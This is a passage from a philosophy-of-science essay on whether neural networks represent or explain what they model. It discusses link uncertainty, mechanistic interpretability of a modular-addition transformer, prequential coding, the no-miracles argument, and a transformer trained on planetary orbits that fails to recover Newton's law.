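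Sullivan accepts that the right key for a network may be unknown, and that opacity may become a problem at this point. Kieval replies that people who use toy models interpret the parts, which is also a point about the key. Schelling decided what the coins stood for before he moved them, whereas a network's users have to look for an interpretation after training. The order may not matter much, since Bohr interpreted the whole numbers in Rydberg's formula only later, and his interpretation was no worse for that. But until someone finds the key, saying that a network represents its target in this way amounts to predicting that a key exists.

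Sullivan also offers an alternative for readers who reject Nguyen's account. Several philosophers hold that idealisations can help people understand something without representing it. On that view, one has to check whether a network's idealisations fail, and Sullivan leaves open when they do. Physicists can say when the frictionless plane will mislead them because they know it leaves out friction, but users of a network usually don't know what it leaves out.

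### Duede's argument from inputs and outputs

Duede argues that a trained network represents a real target because people interpret its inputs and outputs as denoting states of that target. The inputs might be a basketball player's height in centimetres and weight in kilograms, for example, and the output might be points per game. This leaves open how detailed the representation is.

He places models on a scale from fine-grained to highly idealised. In a fine-grained model, most of the parts and the way they fit together mean something in terms of the target. A linear regression comes close, since nearly every variable in it stands for something measured. The handbook chapter *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* draws a similar contrast between other statistical models, which still contain representations of physical quantities, and machine-learning models, which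 contain no explicit ones.

Duede's example of a highly idealised model is the lattice gas automaton, which physicists have used to simulate flowing liquids and gases. Imaginary particles hop between points on a flat grid at equal time steps, and simple rules determine where they go when they meet. The particles behave nothing like molecules, but their average movement over a large area resembles the flow of a real fluid. Physicists could therefore use the automaton to simulate fluids with less computation than it takes to solve the Navier-Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. Anyone who took the grid literally would conclude that water can travel in only a few directions. Duede thinks that people who read a network's units as descriptions of parts of its target risk the same kind of mistake. He also thinks networks differ from the automaton, because they tend to fail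 on data unlike those they learned from, while the automaton applies to a broad class of fluids.

Some researchers believe that networks are much more fine-grained than this. One group trained a network to predict a material's formation enthalpy, the heat absorbed or released when it forms from its elements. They reported that the first layer grouped elements by their position in the periodic table and that later layers had more to do with interactions between elements. They took this as a sign that the network had learned some chemistry. Duede objects that they assumed from the start that the layers represent chemical facts. He argues that a layer doesn't represent the world just because it is a function of the layer before it. Similarly, a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting, not the orchard.

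He also considers the idea that each unit helps represent many things and each thing is represented by many units. He replies that if every unit contributes to everything, only the whole function represents anything. Small changes to the training would alter what every unit does, so we have no reason to expect any particular unit to have a stable meaning.

Duede is right that such claims need independent evidence, but he seems too quick to dismiss the chemistry example. Chemists drew up the periodic table independently of the network, so a match between the table and the groupings in the network's first layer is some evidence that the layer reflects real similarities among elements. To strengthen the case, the researchers would have to show that the network uses these groupings when it makes predictions.

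Duede argues only that nobody has good reason to believe that networks in general are fine-grained, so a particular network might be. He counts networks as highly idealised mainly because nobody can say what most of their parts stand for, so the phrase partly describes what people don't yet know about networks. Philosophers call Schelling's board highly idealised for a different reason. Every coin on the board stands for a household, but the board greatly distorts cities.

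### Whether one has to understand the network

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that link uncertainty limits understanding but argue that opacity does too. They think Sullivan's comparison with factorials fails because people know what a factorial is before they write a program to compute it. Nobody has a comparable rule for recognising a handwritten 7. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them. Schelling's model is a poor comparison too, because Schelling chose its rules and could state them in a sentence.

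They also deny that Deep Patient gives a how-possibly explanation of disease. Sullivan writes that it explains how a single model can predict many diseases, but this is a fact about prediction. An explanation of how schizophrenia could arise has to name a possible cause, and Deep Patient's users can't name one just by running it. This objection seems correct. Jensen (2026) likewise concludes in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan overstates the role of machine-learning models in explanation.

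Räz and Beisbart's best argument is that understanding a network and linking it to the world are not separate tasks. Suppose Deep Patient predicts that a man will develop liver cancer. To test the link, a researcher needs to know whether the network relied on his drinking, his medication or the number of blood tests he has had, because each would require a different study. In a later chapter, Sullivan writes that what matters is the high-level features a model relies on, not the inner details of how it works. The two sides are therefore close, since both want to know which features the network uses and neither asks anyone to follow every weight. Sullivan also accepts, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that people need more transparency when a mistake would do more harm.

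Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, imagines a scientist who trains an ordinary network, uses it to predict a thunderstorm and knows little else about it. Beisbart argues that to understand why the storm occurs, she needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct, good reason to accept it, and the ability to reason with it, for example about what would have happened if the air had been drier.

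The network gives her something like this argument:

1. The temperature, pressure and other inputs have certain values today.
2. Tomorrow's weather depends on these values in the way the network's function specifies.
3. Therefore, there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow.

If the first two statements are true, so is the third. But the second contains no law, cause or mechanism, so the argument doesn't explain why there will be a storm. A conventional weather simulation also turns today's measurements into a forecast, but its programmers wrote the Navier-Stokes equations into it, and these are part of an explanation. Beisbart allows that a network might also contain an explanation, in the sense that a good description of what it computes would include a law or a mechanism, but the scientist has no way of knowing whether it does.

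Researchers sometimes know what a trained network has learned. Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system, then searched for a formula that matched what it had learned and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built Newton's second and third laws into the network. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", though he considers it a significant achievement.

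He also argues that removing link uncertainty may not produce an explanation. Researchers could have excellent evidence that a network tracks the correlations in its target and still not know why those correlations exist. Sullivan could reply that she wants evidence about causes and dependencies, which correlations alone don't supply. That is a fair reading of her paper, but researchers can't look for evidence about a cause until they know which cause the network has picked out. Beisbart has the stronger case on whether a single prediction gives its user an explanation.

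Sullivan's position is stronger when people run a model many times and compare the results. Beisbart describes a study by Knüsel and Baumberger, who trained a random forest (a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees) to reproduce changes in the Earth's temperature. When they removed the human contribution to the Earth's energy balance from the inputs, the model no longer reproduced the observed warming. This result supports the claim that people have caused at least some of the warming, and the researchers did not need to look inside the model to get it.

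The method can go wrong if an input is correlated with a cause the model leaves out. The formula for fire damage, D = 3F, predicts that an extra firefighter will increase the damage, because the analyst's records didn't include the size of the fire. Knüsel and Baumberger could draw their conclusion because climate scientists already know a lot about what affects the Earth's temperature, which is the kind of outside evidence Sullivan says people need.

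### If every useful predictor is a model

Even the barometer that Kieval wanted to exclude seems to represent the weather by Nguyen's standard, since a simple key translates a falling needle into the claim that a storm is likely. Duede's argument appears to count even more things as representations. A network with random weights can have the same input and output labels as a trained one, so it too would represent its target, although very badly. If so, training makes no difference to whether a network represents its target, and we can't infer anything about what its weights have captured from the fact that it represents its target.

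Duede could accept this, since he holds that a bad representation is still a representation. A wildly inaccurate map of Paris is still a map of Paris, and what matters to a visitor is how much she can learn from it. This is a reasonable use of "represent", but it means that calling a network an idealised model does very little to show that it explains anything. Beisbart makes the related point that explanation would be hard to tell apart from description if anything that reproduced a phenomenon also explained it. Fitting a bell curve to people's heights, for instance, doesn't explain why they vary.

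Sullivan also considers the worry that the outside evidence might provide the whole explanation. Once a trial has shown that a drug damages kidneys, doctors no longer need the network that led them to suspect it. She replies that a model can still explain things after people have established the link, as Schelling's does. This is convincing for Schelling's board, which shows how mild preferences about neighbours add up to a segregated city, while surveys can show only that people have those preferences. It is less convincing for Deep Patient, because its users can't follow how the items in a patient's record add up to a prediction.

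Jensen compares trained networks with phenomenological models, which describe observed regularities without giving the mechanism behind them, as Rydberg's formula did before Bohr. She thinks toy models are the wrong comparison. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025) also compare networks with phenomenological models, to argue that people mostly build machine-learning models with little regard for theories about the target. According to Jensen, the obstacle to understanding is "mechanism uncertainty", or uncertainty about the causes that connect the quantities a network shows to be related.

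Her comparison fits Deep Patient better than Sullivan's does. Schelling proposed a mechanism without evidence from real cities, while the researchers at Mount Sinai had data from hundreds of thousands of real patients but no mechanism to explain it. Link uncertainty is still a useful idea for cases like the network that guesses sexual orientation. Its developers had a mechanism in mind, the effect of hormones before birth, but lacked good evidence that the network was tracking this effect on people's faces rather than their grooming and poses.

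## The view that weights contain an algorithm that can be recovered

Sullivan and Duede both argue that a network can represent its target even if nobody knows what its parts do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the parts do. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, describes the field as reverse engineering a network's learned weights into algorithms that people can understand. This assumes that training leaves an algorithm in the weights, although no person put one there.

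On this view, people's failure to read a network's weights isn't evidence that the weights contain no algorithm. Clay tablets written in Linear B list the sheep, oil and wool of Bronze Age Greek palaces. Nobody could read the tablets for fifty years after their discovery, until Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952, though they contained those lists all along. But an unreadable text may also mean nothing, as some scholars suspect of the Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book that nobody has deciphered. Someone who thinks a network's weights encode an algorithm therefore has to show it, preferably by decoding them.

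### A program without its source code

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, did much to start the field of mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), he compares a trained network to a binary whose source code is missing. Programmers write source code, which has named variables and often comments, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long series of machine instructions.

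| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor that runs the binary | Architecture |
| Contents of memory during a run | Activations |
| Variable, or location in memory | Neuron, or a fixed mixture of neurons |

Olah uses the comparison to explain how anyone could understand a network that has too many possible inputs to check one by one, such as one that reads handwritten digits. Many ordinary programs also have too many inputs to check, but engineers can work out what such a program does from its code, which is finite. The weights are also a finite description of everything the network does. A network may have hundreds of billions of weights, but Olah points out that compiled operating systems are also very large, and engineers often manage to understand them eventually.

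The comparison also suggests a reply to Boge and Kieval, who stress that a single weight has no meaning. An instruction to add 5 to the value in a memory location also has no meaning until one knows what the program stores there. In the staircase network, the weight of -2 is easy to interpret once one knows that h2 is positive only when both switches are up. Olah therefore thinks the central task is to divide the activations into parts that people can understand separately. Each weight then describes how one part affects another.

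An engineer who reverse engineers a compiled program knows that readable source code once existed, because the compiler started from it. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah says that training turns an objective directly into weights, with nothing like source code in between. Programmers also lay out memory in ways they can follow, while many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A network also has no specification of its inner workings. If a payroll program should deduct 20% in tax, an engineer can identify a line that deducts 25% as a mistake. An objective such as predicting the next word specifies only the output, so researchers can't check a finding about the network's steps against it.

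These differences make the comparison a good reason to look for an algorithm and a poor reason to expect a readable one.

### The Explanatory View

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend the "Explanatory View". It holds that a network that generalises, or does well on cases it did not train on, contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour. This explanation consists of the computations that lead from its inputs to its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal version an "ur-explanation" and hold that researchers can extract it. They contrast this view with treating a network as an oracle, whose predictions people can trust only for outside reasons such as its track record.

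If a network's weights contain an algorithm that can be recovered, a description of the network can be wrong even when it predicts every output. A table of the staircase network's four possible outputs is behaviourally faithful because it always gives the right answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as how closely the intermediate values in an explanation match the network's activations at each layer. The instruction "count the switches that are up, then subtract two if both are" is also faithful in this sense, because the count is h1 and the subtraction uses h2.

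They adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. In the staircase network, h2 meets the first two conditions, and it misrepresents the property if someone sets it to 1 when only the first switch is up. The output then falls from 1 to -1, and if outputs below 0.5 count as "dark", the network gives the answer for two raised switches. Researchers could also use conditions like these to test the chemistry claim that Duede disputed.

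An ur-explanation explains the network, though, which is different from explaining the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect the two through generalisation. An equation and a pendulum's starting conditions are enough to reproduce a long table of its positions. The two authors argue that the world has regularities that make data compressible in this way, and that a network generalises to the extent that it has learned or approximated them. They also argue that the structures researchers find in networks are real, using a version of the no-miracles argument, which philosophers developed to defend belief in unobservable things such as electrons. They accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty shortcuts. A perfectly faithful explanation of such a network could reveal very little about the world.

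People might also be unable to understand the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts "alien" if they matter to a network's computation but people could never grasp them. The weaker form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like these. They present this as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. This is a serious gap if the question is whether weights explain anything *to a person*, because an algorithm built from alien concepts would explain nothing to anyone, even though it was in the weights.

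### Networks as instruments

Olah and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, have suggested "microscope AI", in which people train a network on data they want to understand and then examine what it has learned, without necessarily using its predictions. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, written by a neuroscientist, similarly describes these techniques as having underappreciated potential for extracting scientific facts from trained models, especially about brains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go furthest, writing that if Explanatory Optimism is true, any knowledge a machine acquires can become human knowledge.

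What people can learn from a recovered algorithm still depends on the data. Researchers who recovered the algorithm in Deep Patient might learn more about hospitals than about disease. But they would at least know which relation to test, as Räz and Beisbart require.

### A network that adds on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) described the algorithm in one small network in unusual detail. The network's task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 50 + 100 gives 37. Each number entered the network as a list of 113 digits, with a 1 in the number's place and 0 everywhere else, so the input did not show that 51 comes after 50. The network was a transformer, the kind of network chatbots use, but with only one layer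 and a little over 220,000 weights.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but still did badly on the test pairs, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late improvement "grokking". Memorised answers can't explain it, because the network had never trained on the test pairs.

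The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found turns addition into rotation. On a clock, adding hours means moving the hand further round, and nobody has to subtract 12 when it passes the top. Let P be the modulus and k a whole number called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/P. The network places the number a at the angle wa. If k is 1, the numbers go round the circle in order, and if k is 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before. The network stores the angle as two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa), in its embedding, the table of weights that converts each input number into activations. It then combines the angles of a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

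cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) - sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a+b-c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. With a modulus of 113, this happens only when c is the correct answer, so that answer gets the highest score.

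One can do this by hand for an ordinary clock, where P = 12, k = 1 and each hour is 30 degrees. Take 9 + 5, which should give 2. If angles run clockwise from the top of the dial, the cosine measures how far up a point is and the sine how far to the right. So 9 has a cosine of 0 and a sine of -1, while 5 has a cosine of -0.866 and a sine of 0.5. The identities give

cosine of the sum = 0 × (-0.866) - (-1) × 0.5 = 0.5

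sine of the sum = (-1) × (-0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

These are the coordinates of 2 o'clock. The score for c = 2 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1. The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, each score 0.866, and 8, which is opposite 2 on the dial, scores -1. No step in the calculation adds 9 to 5 or subtracts 12.

With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the correct one, which scores 1. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 steps of 14 places make 112, almost a full turn. At k = 35, the same answer scores -0.990. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the one off by 8 would score about 1.4.

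### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

If the network works this way, the weights in its embedding should rise and fall in waves as the input number goes from 0 to 112. Nanda and colleagues checked this with a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present in the embedding to any significant degree, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five. Waves at those five frequencies also reproduced the combined weights that turn the last hidden layer's activations into scores, with an error of less than 0.55% of the weights' overall size.

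The formula for cos(w(a+b)) provides a stricter test because it requires the coefficients of its two products to be equal in size and opposite in sign. For k = 14, Nanda and colleagues measured 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) - 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb). In each of ten such measurements, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each frequency, a single wave in a + b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

They then tested whether the network depends on these waves by removing or replacing parts of it and measuring the loss. The loss is the average of -log(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. It is 0 for a network that always gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and 4.73 for one that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

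| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10^-7 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with short formulas in sines and cosines | 2.5 × 10^-7 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10^-7 |
| Keep only the ten wave components of the hidden activations that affect the scores | 1.2 × 10^-7 |
| Remove those ten components | 5.27 |

Removing the ten components made the network worse than uniform guessing, while removing everything else made it slightly better. This is strong evidence that the network uses these waves to add, and that most of the rest is noise.

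Nanda and colleagues also followed the algorithm as it formed. After 1,400 passes the network had memorised its training pairs but did not yet use the five frequencies. The waves grew over the next 8,000 passes, but test performance did not visibly improve because the memorised answers were still interfering. The memorised part then faded under weight decay, a training rule that keeps pulling all weights towards zero. The network got every training pair right both when its weights held a list of answers and when they held a general method, so what the weights contain depends on the stage of training.

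Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, learned the same method with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from one network to the next. Duede's doubt that individual units keep a stable meaning when training changes seems justified here, although the method stayed the same. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that other training settings can produce different circuits for the same sum. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes similar waves and identities in a quite different kind of network, an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

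Multiplication is an even better example of an encoding that only looked unreadable. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but when researchers applied the usual Fourier transform to the weights, they found a jumble of all frequencies. This suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the jumble to the choice of transform. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7:

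| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, one can write both as powers of 3, add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the number with exponent 5. That number is 5, which is correct because 12 - 7 = 5. If one arranges the numbers by exponent before looking for waves, the jumble becomes a few clear frequencies, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. This arrangement follows from the mathematics of multiplication, so the pattern is less likely to be luck than one found by trying many arrangements.

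### The nonlinear layer

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had "fully" reverse engineered the algorithm. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, object that the layer of ReLU units was still a black box. The earlier work described the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the units computed the outputs from the inputs. Running every possible input through the layer confirms that it does its job, but this only produces another table of answers.

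Yip and colleagues studied a simpler version of the network that adds modulo 59. They fixed its attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, so that it could only average the two numbers' points on the circle. The average of 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock points towards 2 o'clock, but 1 + 3 is 4, so the ReLU layer has to double the angle.

They found that the hidden units do this together. Each unit has its own angle φ, which determines how strongly it responds to the averaged position, and its output weights form a wave that is shifted by 2φ. The sum over many units approximates the area under a curve, as if each unit contributed one thin rectangle. The exact area is

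∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b-c)), with φ running from -π to π

The right-hand side is two-thirds of the score in the clock calculation. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the units' sums differed from the exact areas by 3% to 5%. Using only the weights, without running every input, they also proved a limit on the error, but it was much looser, at 48% to 70% depending on the frequency.

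The explanation requires each hidden unit's input and output weights to have the same main frequency, which was true in 100 of the 151 networks they trained. Within those 100, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The attention in Nanda and colleagues' network was not fixed and did some of the multiplying, so these results don't necessarily explain that network's ReLU layer.

### From modular addition to larger networks

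The modular-addition network shows that weights can be more than arbitrary numbers that happen to give good outputs. It is still a procedure, like Briggs's abacus, but the procedure reflects the structure of addition, which is why it works on pairs outside the training data. People can also write it down in a few lines and test it. The weights encode a general rule that can't be read from any single weight.

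The case doesn't show that people can learn something new from a network, because Nanda and colleagues generated the data from a rule they already knew. There was no link uncertainty, since the target was arithmetic itself. Knowing the rule also made the algorithm easier to find. They could recognise the trigonometric identities as a way of adding because they knew the network was adding. Similarly, someone who didn't know that a network was multiplying would have had little reason to arrange the numbers by exponent.

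It also doesn't show that large networks contain algorithms this tidy. Nanda and colleagues point out that their network solved one simple task with a single circuit, a group of parts that together do one job, whereas larger networks do much harder tasks with more and bigger circuits. Their analysis also took a lot of manual work. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) adds that Fourier transforms are elegant but specific to modular addition. For a network like Deep Patient, there may be no short rule to find. The most accurate description of how medical records predict disease could be a list of thousands of weak associations, and a network that had learned it perfectly would still be very hard to summarise.

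In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about understanding networks but concede that no unified framework yet explains why or how they perform so well. They consider complexity the main obstacle, not opacity, since researchers can measure every weight and activation. Some researchers now try to split the weights of language models into parts that each do one job, and only research on these models can establish how much of them is readable.

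### What counts as a mechanistic description

Researchers haven't agreed on what they are trying to produce. Most describe networks in terms of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, calls the feature a "central yet elusive concept" and describes the field as pre-paradigmatic, meaning it lacks a shared framework. Olah considers several definitions. If a feature is a property that people can name, such as the presence of a car in a picture, then by definition no network has features that people don't understand. If it is any function of the input, then an arbitrary mixture of cars and cats is as much a feature as cars are. He prefers to define features as the independent units that a network's activations decompose into, but he admits that this definition is fuzzy.

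Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be about the network itself, not the chatbot or other system built around it. It must also refer to real entities instead of useful fictions, give the causes step by step without gaps, and be falsifiable. Nanda and colleagues' account, the field's best-known success, is about the network itself, and their ablations could have refuted it. But it left the ReLU layer unexplained, so on a strict reading its causal steps had a gap.

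A looser reading might be more sensible, because every description of a network leaves something out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that the right precision, and even the right way to measure it, depends on the explanation's purpose. For example, five cosine waves account for 95% of the variation in the modular-addition network's scores. Someone who wants to know how the network adds can ignore the other 5%, unless they also have to guarantee that it never makes a mistake.

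## Whether accurate prediction shows that relations were learned

The network that adds modulo 113 got every training pair right both before and after it formed a general method, so a perfect score on the training data doesn't show that a network's weights capture a relation. A good score on new data is better evidence, but what it shows is less clear.

### Random labels

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as frogs, ships and lorries, and gave each one a random label, so a frog might be labelled "ship". This left no relation between pictures and labels for a network to learn. Ordinary image networks trained on these photographs still memorised every label, but on new photographs they did no better than guessing, which is right one time in ten.

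A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and their arbitrary labels are 0, 1 and 0. This network gets all three right:

y = ReLU(x - 1) - 2 × ReLU(x - 2)

Each unit bends the line at one point. If a fourth input, x = 4, has the label 1, adding 2 × ReLU(x - 3) gives the right answer there without changing the outputs for the first three. With enough units, a network can store any list of answers this way.

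Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this result and accept that a network trained on randomised data may memorise without ever learning to generalise. But the result doesn't show that networks trained on real data only memorise. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of network with the correct labels, it correctly classified well over 80% of the photographs that were not in its training data.

### Counting bits

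Description length offers a more exact way to tell a relation from a list. Suppose Ann has 1,000 photographs with the labels "cat" and "dog", in equal numbers, and Ben has the same photographs without the labels. Ann can send him a table of the labels at one bit each, which comes to 1,000 bits. If she knows a rule that is right 95% of the time and takes 50 bits to write down, she can send the rule and then correct its mistakes. In an efficient code, an event with probability p costs log2(1/p) bits, so her message costs

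- 50 bits for the rule
- 950 × log2(1/0.95) = 70 bits for the cases it gets right
- 50 × log2(1/0.05) = 216 bits for the cases it gets wrong

The total is about 336 bits, a saving of 664. Luck can't explain a saving that large. If the labels were coin tosses, any code that Ann and Ben agreed on in advance would have at most a 1 in 2^k chance of saving k bits or more. For a saving of 10 bits, that is already below 1 in 1,000. They have to agree on the code in advance because Ann could otherwise invent a one-bit symbol that means "these 1,000 labels".

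Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as compressibility, but they point out that a compressed description isn't always an explanation, since a zip file doesn't generally help anyone understand the original data.

Large networks fail this test if one counts the bits in their weights. One network that Zhang and colleagues trained had about 1.6 million weights, which take more than 50 million bits to store at the usual 32 bits each. A table of the 50,000 labels takes only about 166,000 bits. By this count the network is a far longer description of the labels than the table, even when it was trained on the correct labels and recognises new photographs well.

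Prequential (short for "predictive sequential") coding avoids the problem because Ann never sends the weights. She and Ben start with identical networks and agree on how to train them. Before she sends a label, each network computes a probability p for it, and sending the label takes log2(1/p) bits. Both networks then train on that label, so they remain identical. Because the networks predict each label before training on it, memorising past labels saves bits only if it helps predict later ones.

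The same method works for learners much simpler than a network. Suppose ten labels in a row are all 1, and before each label the learner gives 1 a probability of (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of labels so far + 2). The probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, and their product is 1/11. The ten labels then take log2(11), or about 3.5 bits, instead of 10. With coin tosses, a learner that always gives one side a probability of 90% does worse than the table. It uses 0.15 bits when it is right and 3.3 when it is wrong, or about 1,737 bits for 1,000 tosses.

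Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier reported in 2018 that deep networks compress the labels of standard image collections well when compression is measured with a prequential code. A short prequential code shows that the data contain regularities and that the network picks them up soon enough to predict cases it has not trained on, but it doesn't show which regularities these are. A network that recognises eagles by their blurred backgrounds also compresses the labels, and so does the formula for fire damage that gets the effect of firefighters backwards.

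The total also depends on the whole course of training. The modular-addition network's early wrong answers would add many bits to its prequential code, although its final weights contain a nearly exact rule.

### The no-miracles argument

Philosophers of science have long argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Some have extended the argument to AI. AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins it did not train on, and on this argument, that would be astonishing luck if nothing in the network matched how sequences determine shapes. This version of the argument is about whether a network matches the world, unlike the version that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use.

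Training explains how engineers came to have a network that predicts well, since they keep adjusting it until it does, but not why its weights work on new proteins. An identical file of weights that came about by accident would predict just as well, so something about the weights themselves must make them work.

More seriously, the argument doesn't account for how common such matches are. Suppose that 90% of networks that match their target's structure predict well, and that 10% of the others do too. If only 10 networks in 1,000 match their targets, 9 of them will predict well, but so will 99 of the other 990. A network that predicts well would then have only about an 8% chance of matching its target.

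Defenders of the argument reply that one can estimate how many networks match their targets from how many predict well. Suppose scientists try 400 networks and 120 predict well. If, as before, 90% of the networks that match their targets predict well and 10% of the others do, then 100 of the 400 must match, because 90% of 100 plus 10% of 300 is 120. So 90 of the 120 successful networks, or 75%, match their targets.

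This answer depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of the networks that don't match their targets still predict well. If the rate is 25% instead, and 120 networks still succeed, then only about 31 networks match. About 28 of those predict well, or 23% of the 120 successes. The argument therefore needs evidence about how often a network can predict well without matching the structure of its target.

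In a newer version of the argument, *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) concludes only that successful networks contain "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were also *about* something. Its main example is GraphCast, an AI system that forecasts global weather. A critic who thinks that only people can make one thing stand for another could still accept that something inside GraphCast corresponds to the weather. The weaker claim avoids a long dispute about the word "represent", but it doesn't provide the missing number.

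### A network trained on orbits

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This let him predict where planets would be but not explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from his laws of motion and gravitation, which also apply to many things besides planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also get from prediction to Newton's laws. A foundation model is a network trained on a large body of data and then adapted to other tasks.

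Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position in each sequence. They left out the planets' pull on one another because it is tiny next to the Sun's. Each coordinate ran from -50 to 50 astronomical units, where one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. They divided this range into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and gave the network each bin as a separate token rather than an ordinary number.

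The network predicted orbits accurately in solar systems it had not seen, so it had clearly not just memorised its training data. Its predictions there had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The network also did much better than repeating a planet's last position, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

To find out what it had learned instead, Vafa and colleagues used an inductive bias probe, which trains a network a little further on a small new task and examines how it predicts the cases it was not given. The probe is based on the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible function. A method that does well must therefore favour some functions over others. According to Newton, a planet's next position depends on the state of the system, which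 consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that had learned this should use the state to predict the missing cases in a new task.

Vafa and colleagues created 100 small tasks in which the right answer was a simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. They compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple learner that received the true state. If two orbits have nearly the same state, the network should give them similar answers whatever the task. It often gave them different answers, and it gave similar answers to orbits with very different states.

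### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on force itself. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and the Sun as

F = G × m1 × m2 / r²

where m1 and m2 are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They trained the network further on the orbits of the planets in our own solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. A very simple method, which looked up the two most similar known cases by their true state, did well with the same amount of data.

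They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems and ran a symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. They did this separately for five random samples of solar systems, each of which they call a galaxy.

| Sample | Formula for the force, apart from a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m1 × m2 / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r - 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m2) |
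| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m1)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m1)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m2))) |

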